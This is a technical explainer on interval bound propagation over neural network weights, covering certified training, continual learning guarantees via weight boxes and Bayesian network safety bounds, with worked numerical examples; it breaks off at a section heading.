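# Interval bound propagation over neural network weights: worst-case training and its limits on network size

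## Forgetting, safe regions of weights and interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation over weights is a method for proving that a neural network will keep an ability while people change its weights, the adjustable numbers it uses to compute outputs. The method replaces each weight with an interval, or range of values, and calculates limits on every output the network could produce with its weights anywhere in those intervals. If the worst case within the limits is still acceptable, any later change that keeps each weight inside its interval is safe, and this can be proved before anyone decides what the change will be.

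People who run such networks have practical reasons to want a proof of this kind. They have to update a model when data shift, new vulnerabilities turn up or regulations change. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) warn in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that even a benign update can make a classifier lose a skill, or make a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) lose some of the safe behaviour its developers trained into it. Validating the whole model again after every update can be too expensive or slow, and it is impossible if the old data are gone.

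### Weights, scores and losses

A simple network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds an adjustable number called the bias. The term "weights" usually includes biases. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

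The last layer of a network that sorts inputs into classes produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right class. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.13 if the first class is right and 2.13 if the second is. Training lowers the average loss over many examples by making many small changes to the weights.

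### Continual learning and its benchmarks

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as incremental learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that small networks drastically forgot a first set of data after only a little training on a second. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than forgetting in people. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that the harm to old tasks would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

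A neural network must change its weights to learn something new, but those changes can make it forget what it learned before. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability means keeping old abilities and plasticity means being able to acquire new ones. Most methods balance the two but guarantee neither. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples from old tasks into the new training, and regularisation methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for those tasks. Giving each task its own part of the network does prevent forgetting, but someone must then tell the network which task it is performing every time it runs.

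*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts experiments by how much information about the task the network is given at test time, which matters a great deal. The standard illustration is Split MNIST, which divides the MNIST handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). Suppose the test image is a 7.

- In the task-incremental setting, the network knows that the image comes from the pair 6 and 7, and has to choose between them.
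- In the domain-incremental setting it does not know the pair and has to say only whether the digit is the first or the second of its pair. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) notes that this amounts to telling even digits from odd ones.
- In the class-incremental setting it does not know the pair either, and has to name the digit.

Split CIFAR-10 does the same with ten classes of small colour photographs. Split CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and experimenters choose how many tasks to divide them into. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) used twenty tasks of five classes. The number of possible answers determines the accuracy of random guessing, and an accuracy guarantee at or below that level is worthless.

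| Benchmark | Tasks | Classes per task | Guessing, task- or domain-incremental | Guessing, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 5 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 1% |

Wołczyk and colleagues also measured ordinary training on Split MNIST, with no protection against forgetting. After the last of the five tasks, average accuracy across all five was 96.3% in the task-incremental setting, 64.6% in the domain-incremental and 19.0% in the class-incremental. A network that labelled every image "8" or "9", the last digits it saw, and got all the 8s and 9s right would score about 20%, close to the class-incremental result. Training on all ten digits at once gave 98.5%. The task-incremental setting is therefore an easy test of forgetting, and a high score there is much weaker evidence that a method prevents it than the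 same score in the other two.

### Remembering as staying in an intersection

In a network with only two weights, every setting of the weights is a point on a plane, and the settings that do well enough on one task form a region of that plane. With a million weights, the plane becomes a million-dimensional space, but each task still has its region. A network that still performs all its tasks has its weights in the intersection of those regions.

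Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) formalized this picture in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. They start from a yes-or-no criterion, for example that the average loss on a task is at most some number ε, and write SATₜ for the set of weight settings that meet it on task t. They call a learner optimal if its weights after task t always lie in SAT₁ ∩ SAT₂ ∩ … ∩ SATₜ. Any setting in this intersection will do, so "optimal" here does not mean best possible. At each new task, the learner must find a point that belongs both to the intersection so far and to the new region. A method that can always find such a point can also decide whether one exists, so optimal continual learning is at least as hard as deciding whether two such sets intersect.

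From this they prove their first theorem, that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the regions that can occur include all polytopes (polygons generalized to any number of dimensions) or all tropical hypersurfaces (the sets of points where the flat pieces of certain piecewise-linear functions meet). NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves such problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

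The polytope half of the theorem is weaker than it looks. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model that must come within ε of the target on every example. Each example puts two linear inequalities on the weights, so the region is a polytope. But as Fukuda (2004) explains in *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the intersection of two*, polytopes given by inequalities can be intersected by joining their lists of inequalities. Linear programming can then find a common point, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. The hardness proofs in Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* concern listing all the corners or faces of an intersection when at least one of the polytopes is given as a list of corners, but a learner needs only one point. The tropical half is better supported. Deciding whether tropical hypersurfaces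 have a common point is hard in general, although *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* gives polynomial methods for any fixed number of them, so the difficulty comes from the length of the sequence.

For real networks, the pessimism is justified for a different reason, since training on even one task is hard. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, showed that deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a threshold is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect that problem to be harder than those in NP. According to the survey *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Bertschinger and colleagues extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs.

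All of this is about the worst case, but everyday training often finds good weights for a single task. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) note that one can avoid the question of whether the regions meet by assuming that they do. Their ideal learner keeps the full set of best weights for the first task, then the subset that is also best for the second, and so on, so it never forgets. They concede that nobody can build it at present, because computing even the first full set is too hard.

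Memory is a further obstacle. The second theorem of Knoblauch and colleagues groups together weight settings that pass exactly the same tasks. Under mild conditions, an optimal learner must store enough information to recover at least one member of every group that past tasks have not ruled out. They call this perfect memory and think it explains why replay tends to beat regularisation. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) shows that, in a related model, a learner that sees each task once needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks in the worst case. A learner that can go through the sequence repeatedly needs less, and with a number of passes that grows only logarithmically, it needs nearly as little memory as for a single task.

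### Why boxes

The exact region of good weights is hard to find, hard to intersect with other such regions, and takes a lot of memory to store. One option is to keep a simpler shape that lies wholly inside it. The simplest useful shape is a weight box, or hyperrectangle, which is the set of all weight settings in which each weight lies in its own interval. The midpoint of each interval is its centre, and half its length is its radius.

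A box is easy to compute with because each weight can be handled separately. Storing it takes two numbers per weight, so 200 numbers fully describe a box over 100 weights, even though it has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, more than 10³⁰. The intersection of two boxes runs, for each weight, from the larger of the two lower ends to the smaller of the two upper ends. For example, [0.2, 0.8] and [0.5, 1.1] give [0.5, 0.8]. If the lower end comes out above the upper end for any weight, the boxes do not intersect. Projection, which moves a proposed setting to the nearest point of the box, is just as easy. A weight of 0.95 that must stay in [0.5, 0.8] becomes 0.8, and a weight already inside its interval does not change. The ease of these operations is the basis for Wołczyk and colleagues' claim that boxes bring continual learning back to polynomial time.

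Keeping the weights inside a safe box reduces plasticity, because the box can exclude other weights that also solve the task. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first task has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and an error of up to 0.5 is acceptable. The acceptable weights are those with w₁ + w₂ between 1.5 and 2.5, which form an infinite diagonal strip. The box with centre (1, 1) and radius 0.25 just fits inside this strip, but it excludes (2, 0), which also solves the task with zero error.

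A second task then arrives with input (1, −1), target 1 and the same tolerance, so w₁ − w₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The two strips overlap in a diamond centred on (1.5, 0.5). The first box touches that diamond only at the corner (1.25, 0.75), which leaves one usable setting of the weights and no freedom to adjust them for a third task. A box of the same size centred on (1.5, 0.5) would have satisfied both tasks everywhere, but the first task's data gave no reason to prefer it. Peng and colleagues make the general point that a learner that keeps only part of the set of good solutions may discard the solutions required for later tasks.

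### Adding and multiplying intervals

A box is easy to work with, but it is hard to show that the whole box lies inside the good region, because it contains infinitely many weight settings. Testing a sample of them proves nothing about the others. Testing every corner is infeasible for any real network, and would not be enough anyway, because with several layers the worst setting can lie in the interior. Interval arithmetic, which numerical analysts use to track rounding and measurement errors, covers the whole box in one calculation.

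The rule for addition is to add the lower ends and add the upper ends:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].

In the two-weight model, both weights lie in [0.75, 1.25] and the output on the first task is their sum, so the output lies in [0.75, 1.25] + [0.75, 1.25] = [1.5, 2.5]. This one calculation proves that the first task is safe for every setting of the weights in the box.

Multiplication needs more care, because a negative factor turns an interval round. The rule is to form all four products of the ends and keep the smallest and the largest:

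[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].

For a weight in [−1, 2] and an incoming signal in [3, 4], the four products of the endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. The lower end comes from the lowest weight and the *highest* signal. Multiplying the two lower ends would give −3 and miss some possible values. In the first layer of a network, the input is a known number, or an interval of length zero. From the second layer on, the signals are intervals too, so the full four-product rule applies.

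Such a calculation is a proof because its bounds are sound, meaning that no point in the region can violate them. For the sum of the two weights above, [1.5, 2.5] is sound, and so is [0, 10], though it is too loose to be of much use. The interval [1.6, 2.4] is not sound, because the setting (0.75, 0.75) gives 1.5. Addition and multiplication by these rules are each sound, and so is any chain of sound steps, because each step starts from an interval that contains every value that can occur there. Strictly, the computer must also round lower ends down and upper ends up, since rounding a lower end of 0.37 to 0.4 would lose the values in between.

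A sound method therefore never certifies a box that contains a bad network. If its bounds are loose, however, it may fail to certify a box in which every network is good, and the user then has to settle for a smaller box, which leaves less room to learn.

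## 2018 to 2021: interval bounds move from inputs to weights

By 2018, researchers were using interval arithmetic to defend neural networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They kept the weights fixed and used the intervals to describe the altered inputs.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) sought to prove that no small change to an image could change a network's answer. They let each pixel's value change by at most ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The permitted images then form a box around the original, with one interval per pixel. A failed attack does not prove that the network classifies every image in the box correctly. In one of their examples, an attack with 200 steps and ten random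 restarts could not make a small network misread a handwritten 8 at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found an image in the same box that the network read as a 2.

### Input boxes and fixed weights

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the box of inputs and computes a new box after each layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each box by its centre μ and its radius r, both of which are lists with one number per signal. For a layer that multiplies its signals by a weight matrix W and adds biases b, the rule is

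new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. To see why, suppose signal j differs from its centre by up to rⱼ. It can then change output i by at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, in either direction. The worst case is that every signal pushes the output the same way, and some point in the box does exactly that. The interval for each single output is therefore as tight as possible, given the box that went into the layer.

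For example, suppose a layer has no biases and its two rows of weights are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). If the input is (1, 0.5) with a radius of 0.1 on each number, the output centres are 0.5 and 1. The output radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so the outputs lie in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.85, 1.15].

The activation function comes next. If it never decreases, as with the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, applying it to both ends of the interval gives the lowest and highest outputs. The ReLU turns [−0.3, 0.5] into [0, 0.5] and leaves both intervals in the example unchanged.

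An ordinary forward pass needs one matrix multiplication per layer. The centre-radius rule needs two, and the same calculation with lower and upper bounds would need four. Gowal and colleagues therefore use centres and radii for the matrix layers and lower and upper bounds for the activations. On their smallest MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Another certified method took two minutes.

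They also found a way to tighten the last step. Proving that a classification is safe requires only a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's logit and each other logit. Suppose the example has a second layer with fixed rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5). Bounding the two logits separately gives [1.15, 1.85] and [−0.275, 0.275], which guarantees the first class a lead of only 0.875. Subtracting the second row from the first before propagating gives a single row (2, 0.5) and raises the guaranteed lead to 1.025. This is still somewhat loose, since the true minimum is 1.125.

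### Training with a slowly growing box

If a network has had only ordinary training, IBP bounds on it are often too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues responded by training the network to have good bounds. Their loss is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss)

where the worst-case loss is the cross-entropy computed from the least favourable logits that the bounds allow, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The rules above consist of simple arithmetic, so training can adjust the weights to lower this loss in the usual way.

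The training schedule mattered a great deal. Training begins with a warm-up in which κ is 1 and ε is 0, which is ordinary training. Then κ falls steadily to a half or to zero while ε rises steadily to its target. On MNIST the warm-up lasted 2,000 steps and the ramp 10,000, out of 60,000. On CIFAR-10 the ramp took 50,000 of 100,000 steps. Gowal and colleagues also tried starting at the full ε on MNIST, with a target of 0.4. The best accuracy was 11.35%, which is what a network would score by answering "1" to every test image. They attribute this to the intervals inside larger networks, which explode if ε is large from the start.

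With the schedule, the method produced the best certified results of its time on most of the benchmarks tested. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images for which the network provably classifies every point in the input box correctly.

| Data and ε | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IBP training | Certified accuracy, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
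| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.3% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.3% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 51.2% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

The largest network in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 17 million parameters, and the ImageNet network had 8 million. The ImageNet network's certified accuracy of 6.1% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes, but achieving it reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by more than two thirds.

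The most surprising result is that IBP training can produce networks on which crude interval bounds are nearly as good as exact verification. Gowal and colleagues checked the smaller networks with a solver that can compute exact answers but needs much more computation. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone could not rule out errors on 68.4% of images, and the solver reduced this only to 68.0%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where the figures were 55.9% and 50.0%. Networks with such tight bounds are a restricted kind. Their first-layer filters consist mostly of values near zero, and Gowal and colleagues conclude that IBP training strongly limits what a network of a given size can do.

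Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best certified training still relies on IBP, although the resulting networks remain far less accurate on unaltered images than conventional ones. When they tuned old and new methods with equal care, they found that the newer ones did clearly better at small ε, but that progress since 2018 was marginal at larger ε.

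### Making the weights intervals too

Interval bound propagation can also be used when the input is a known image and the weights are uncertain. The input box for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions whatever the size of the network, but a weight box for the 17-million-parameter network would have 17 million. Uncertain weights also add uncertainty at every layer, whereas an uncertain input adds it only at the first.

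The four-product rule gives the exact range of each weight times its signal, but applying it to every pair separately is slow. Much of the speed of neural networks on computers comes from highly optimised routines for multiplying whole matrices, and these routines have no step for picking the smallest of four products.

Splitting the weights by sign avoids this step. With fixed weights, an output is lowest when each positive weight receives its lowest signal and each negative weight its highest. In the formulas below, p and q are the lists of lowest and highest signals, W⁺ is the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the lowest output as W⁺p + W⁻q + b and the highest as W⁺q + W⁻p + b.

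Now let each weight range from its entry in a matrix L of lower ends to its entry in a matrix U of upper ends, and suppose that no signal is negative. This is true of any signal that has passed through a ReLU, and of pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A product of a weight and a non-negative signal is lowest when the weight is lowest, so only L matters for the lower end. Each entry of L then takes the lowest signal if it is positive and the highest if it is negative. The upper end works the same way with U:

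lowest output = L⁺p + L⁻q + lowest bias

highest output = U⁺q + U⁻p + highest bias

This is the endpoint rule. It takes four ordinary matrix products, and *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* (Nguyen, 2010) shows that it gives the exact range when one of the two factors is non-negative. The rule doesn't apply as it stands if signals can have either sign, as they can after tanh. In the first layer, however, the input consists of known numbers, so one can split it by sign and pair the positive entries with L and the negative ones with U to get the lower end.

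The alternative is to extend the centre-radius rule, using a product formula that Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, analysed for matrices in general. Let W now hold the centres of the weight intervals and E their radii. An actual weight matrix is W + D, where no entry of D is larger in size than the matching entry of E. An actual list of signals is μ + d, where no entry of d is larger in size than the matching entry of r. Multiplying out gives

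(W + D)(μ + d) = Wμ + Wd + Dμ + Dd.

The first term is the new centre, apart from the bias. The other three can be no larger in size than |W|r, E|μ| and Er, so the output's distance from the new centre is at most

|W|r + E(|μ| + r),

plus the radius of the bias if it has one. If the weights are fixed, E is zero and this is the rule of Gowal and colleagues again. It works for signals of either sign.

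The formula is sound but can be loose, because the three terms cannot always reach their worst values together. If a weight and a signal are both positive, their product is lowest when both are at their lower ends. D and d are then both negative, so Dd is positive and raises the product slightly, but the formula's lower bound is calculated as if Dd lowered it. Rump proved that the resulting radius is never more than 1.5 times the true one, for single products and for whole matrix products.

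The excess is usually smaller when the intervals are narrow. If the radii of the two factors are fractions e and f of the size of their centres, the ratio for a single product is at most 1 + ef/(e + f). For a weight known to within 10% and a signal known to within 15%, this limit is 1.06. The ratio reaches 1.5 when both intervals extend to zero. In Nguyen's example, [0, 2] × [0, 4], the true product is [0, 8], but the centre-radius rule gives [−4, 8]. Such intervals are common in networks because a ReLU sets many lower ends to zero and many weights are small. Rump found that the excess did not build up when he combined operations in his tests, but he warned against using the method for long calculations with very wide intervals.

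The table gives the number of full matrix products for each layer after the first.

| Calculation | Matrix products per layer | Interval for each output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | 1 | none |
| Input box, fixed weights, centre-radius rule | 2 | exact |
| Weight box, endpoint rule, non-negative signals | 4 | exact |
| Weight box, centre-radius rule | 3 | radius up to 1.5 times too large |

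Bounding a network over a weight box therefore takes roughly three or four forward passes, however many networks the box contains. Nguyen counts four products for Rump's method as well, because a strict proof must compute the centre twice, once rounding down and once rounding up. The computation is modest and well suited to graphics processors. In their paper on *HINT*, a later method for continual learning, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) point out that a processor can compute the centres and the radii at the same time.

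### A two-layer example

The rules are easiest to compare on a small network. This example reuses the two layers from above, with rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 1) in the first and (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5) in the second, no biases, and a ReLU after the first layer. The input is now exactly (1, 0.5), and every weight has a radius of 0.1. The possible values of the eight weights form an eight-dimensional box with 256 corners.

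In the first layer, the centres are

1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.

The input has no radius, so the new radius is E|x|, which is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 for both units. The hidden signals lie in [0.35, 0.65] and [0.85, 1.15]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

For the first logit, both second-layer weights lie in [0.9, 1.1]. The endpoint rule gives

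lowest: 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.08

highest: 1.1 × 0.65 + 1.1 × 1.15 = 1.98.

For the second logit, the weights lie in [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.4, 0.6]. The first is negative, so it takes the opposite end of its signal:

lowest: −1.1 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.85 = −0.375

highest: −0.9 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 1.15 = 0.375.

The first logit is at least 1.08 and the second is at most 0.375, so if the first class is the right one, every network in the box classifies this input correctly.

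The centre-radius rule puts the first logit's centre at 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The known part of the weights contributes 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 to the radius, and their uncertainty contributes 0.1 × (0.65 + 1.15) = 0.18. The total is 0.48, so the interval is [1.02, 1.98]. Its upper end agrees with the endpoint rule, but its lower end is 0.06 too low because the centre-radius rule subtracts the small term Dd when it should add it. The second logit has centre 0 and radius 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405, so its interval is [−0.405, 0.405], which is slightly too wide at both ends.

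| | Endpoint rule | Centre-radius rule |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | [1.08, 1.98] | [1.02, 1.98] |
| Second logit | [−0.375, 0.375] | [−0.405, 0.405] |

The radii are about 7% and 8% too large. This does not change the verdict here, but in a deeper network the wider intervals would enter the next layer and grow further.

### Weight boxes for Bayesian neural networks

An early use of weight boxes involved Bayesian neural networks and was unrelated to forgetting. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Training fits this distribution to the data, and each prediction uses networks sampled from it. Because such a network gives some indication of how uncertain it is, researchers hoped it would also resist adversarial examples better.

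Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out to certify that resistance. Given a box of inputs and a condition on the output, for example that one class keeps the highest score, they asked how likely it is that a network drawn from the distribution meets the condition for every input in the box. This probability equals the total probability of all the weight settings that are safe in this sense. Finding the whole safe region is too hard, so they looked for boxes inside it. Their method has five steps:

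1. Draw a weight setting at random from the distribution.
2. Build a box around it. The radius for each weight is the variance of that weight multiplied by a chosen margin.
3. Propagate the input box and the weight box through the network together, using the four-product rule, and check whether every output in the final box meets the condition.
4. Keep the weight box if it passes, discard it if it fails, and repeat thousands of times.
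5. Merge boxes that overlap, then add up the probability that the distribution assigns to the boxes.

The sum is a certified lower bound on the true probability, however the boxes are chosen. A larger margin lets each box capture more probability but makes the box more likely to fail the check. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for bounding the effects of altered training data, lists this approach among the earlier work most similar to its own because it treats inputs and weights as variables at the same time.

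The last step becomes harder as networks grow. Wicker and colleagues approximate the distribution by an independent normal distribution for each weight, so the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. For a single box to hold 90% of the probability in a network with 670,000 weights, each interval can leave out only about one six-millionth of its weight's distribution, so it must extend more than five standard deviations either side of the mean. Every network in that wide box must pass the check, so the method can give a high bound only if training has left the weights with little uncertainty compared with what the task tolerates.

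After a small test on fitting a curve to noisy data, the next experiment used a system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The network had four inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and nine possible pieces of advice, for a total of about 7,000 weights. Two of the safety conditions required the network to recommend climbing or descending throughout certain regions of the input space, and two ruled out such advice in other regions. IBP certified probabilities of at least 0.97 for the first pair and 0.9999 for the second, in between 26 and 136 seconds. Linear bound propagation, which encloses each signal between two sloping linear functions instead of two constants, raised the lowest figure from 0.970 to 0.987 but took about five times as long.

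The MNIST experiments used much larger networks, some with more than a million weights. With two hidden layers of 256 units (about 270,000 weights), IBP certified a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. With 512 units per layer (about 670,000 weights), the average certified bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks, so the intervals had lost little precision.

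However, the input boxes in these tests were very small. Wicker and colleagues used ε = 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and ε = 0.001 for those with two. The second value is about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and a hundredth of the smallest ε that Gowal and colleagues used on MNIST. The comparison is not quite fair because the weights were uncertain too, but it shows how little the inputs could vary in networks with two hidden layers. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) added boxes of weights in which every network is unsafe. Subtracting their total probability from one gives an upper bound on the probability of safety.

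In the 2020 experiments, Wicker and colleagues placed their weight boxes around networks that were already trained, and that training had not encouraged the safe regions to be large or box-shaped. Gowal and colleagues had shown that, for input boxes, training on the bounds could make crude intervals nearly exact. Doing the same for weight boxes requires a loss that covers every network in the box.

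## 2022: a worst-case loss that covers every network in a box

Gowal and colleagues had computed a worst-case cross-entropy over altered images. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk and colleagues computed it over a weight box instead. For each example, this gives an upper bound on the loss of every network in the box.

Training would ideally use the exact highest loss in the box, but that is too hard to compute. Input boxes have the same problem, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes two substitutes for them. An attack that finds a bad input gives a lower bound on the worst loss, and a bounding method gives an upper bound, which is the only one of the two that can support a guarantee.

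Uncertain weights make the exact problem harder still. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asked whether faults in a network's stored weights can make it unsafe. In the worst case, this is as hard as training a network, even if the network has no non-linear functions and each weight can move only within a narrow interval. For such networks with fixed weights, all previously studied verification problems can be solved in polynomial time. Uncertain weights make the problem harder because each is an unknown that multiplies another unknown, the incoming signal, whereas a fixed weight is a constant. Wurm's problem also lets the input vary. Finding the worst loss on one known image is a narrower problem, but it involves the same products of unknowns.

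### The worst corner of the logit box

Let zᵢ be the logit of class i and y the right class. The formula for cross-entropy then simplifies to

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Only the differences between logits matter.

Interval bound propagation over a weight box gives an interval for each logit, and together these intervals form a box of logits. The worst-case cross-entropy is the loss at one corner of that box, where the right class has its lowest logit and every other class has its highest. Theorem 3.1 of Wołczyk and colleagues states that this number is at least as large as the loss of every network in the weight box. The proof has three steps:

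1. Lowering the right logit increases every term in the sum, and raising a wrong logit increases one term and leaves the others alone. Both changes raise the loss.
2. Starting from any point in the logit box, move the right logit down to its lower end and each wrong logit up to its upper end. The loss never falls along the way, and the path ends at the chosen corner. That corner therefore has the highest loss in the logit box. With ten classes the box has 1,024 corners, but there is no need to check the others.
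3. The bounds are sound, so the logits of every network in the weight box lie in the logit box. None of these networks can have a higher loss than the corner.

The proof works for any sound method of finding the logit box. The result is always an upper bound on the worst loss, and tighter logit intervals bring it closer to the true value.

The theorem needs "at least" because the two sides can be equal. They are equal if every radius is zero, since the box then contains a single network. They are also equal for a one-layer network, because each logit has its own weights and some network in the box therefore produces the worst corner exactly. In general, there may be no network in the box that produces it. The published proof wrongly concludes that the loss at this corner is the maximum over the logits the networks can produce, when it is only an upper bound on that maximum.

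### A gap caused by one hidden signal

In the two-layer example, the worst-case loss is about twice the ordinary loss. The input is (1, 0.5), every weight has a radius of 0.1, and the first class is correct. At the centre of the box the logits are 1.5 and 0, so the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.201. The endpoint rule gave a lowest first logit of 1.08 and a highest second logit of 0.375. The first class therefore leads by at least 0.705 throughout the box, and the worst-case cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^−0.705) = 0.402.

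No network in the box has a loss that high. The first logit falls to 1.08 only if the second hidden signal is at its lowest value, 0.85. The second logit rises to 0.375 only if the same signal is at its highest value, 1.15. The signal cannot have both values at once. Using 0.85 in both places lowers the second logit to

−0.9 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.195,

and the lead becomes 1.08 − 0.195 = 0.885. This is the true minimum, so the true worst loss is ln(1 + e^−0.885) = 0.346. The missing 0.18 of lead is the second logit's highest weight on that signal, 0.6, times the width of the signal's interval, 0.3.

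This is the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats two uses of the same quantity as unrelated. For a weight w in [0.9, 1.1], the expression w − w is always zero, but interval subtraction gives [−0.2, 0.2]. The first hidden signal doesn't cause this problem in the example, because its weights in the two logits have opposite signs. A low value lowers the right logit and raises the wrong one, so the same value is the worst case for both.

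Looseness of this kind can prevent the bounds from proving that a correct network is correct. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a small network and a box of inputs. The wrong class trails by at least 0.3 everywhere in the box, so the network is always right there, but the interval bounds allow the wrong class to lead by as much as 0.6.

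Bounding the difference between the logits directly closes the gap in the running example. Gowal and colleagues merged the last layer with the subtraction for fixed weights, and the same can be done with intervals. To subtract one interval from another, take the lowest minus the highest and the highest minus the lowest. The two rows of the last layer then become one row of differences:

[0.9, 1.1] − [−1.1, −0.9] = [1.8, 2.2]

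[0.9, 1.1] − [0.4, 0.6] = [0.3, 0.7].

The lowest lead is 1.8 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.885. This is exact because each of the eight weights now appears only once in the calculation, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous formula when each variable appears only once.

The trick does not always give an exact bound. With three or more classes, the worst weights for one wrong class may differ from the worst weights for another, so there may be no single network in the box that reaches all the largest differences at once. With another hidden layer, signals from the first would feed several units in the second, and a subtraction at the end could not undo the resulting looseness. Gowal and colleagues found that merging the last layer brought a small but consistent improvement for boxes of inputs. Wołczyk and colleagues bound each logit separately in their loss, which is still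 sound but can be looser.

### From one example to a whole task

For a task with many examples, Wołczyk and colleagues average the worst-case cross-entropy over the examples. This average is also an upper bound on the worst-case average loss, because the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the average. It adds further looseness because the maximum for each example may come from a different setting of the weights, while a real network uses one setting for all of them.

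Suppose a model has one adjustable weight w, between 0.5 and 1.5, and the correct class leads by w on one example and by 2 − w on another. The worst loss on each example is 0.474, reached at w = 0.5 for the first and w = 1.5 for the second, so the bound on the average loss is 0.474. But at either of these values the other example's loss is only 0.201, so no single network in the interval has an average loss above 0.338.

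Certified accuracy works in the same way. An example is certified if the lowest logit of the right class is higher than the highest logit of every other class. Every network in the box classifies all the certified examples correctly, so none has an accuracy below the certified share. The worst network's accuracy may be considerably higher than this share. If w ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 in the small model, some networks get the first example wrong and others get the second wrong, so the certified accuracy is 0%. But no network gets both wrong, so the true minimum is 50%.

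The worst-case loss also limits how many examples can go uncertified. If an example is not certified, at least one wrong class can match or beat the right one in the logit box, so its worst-case loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. An average worst-case loss of 0.0693 therefore means that at least 90% of the examples are certified. The running example has a worst-case loss of 0.402, which is below 0.693, so it is certified.

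### Why the guarantee survives later tasks

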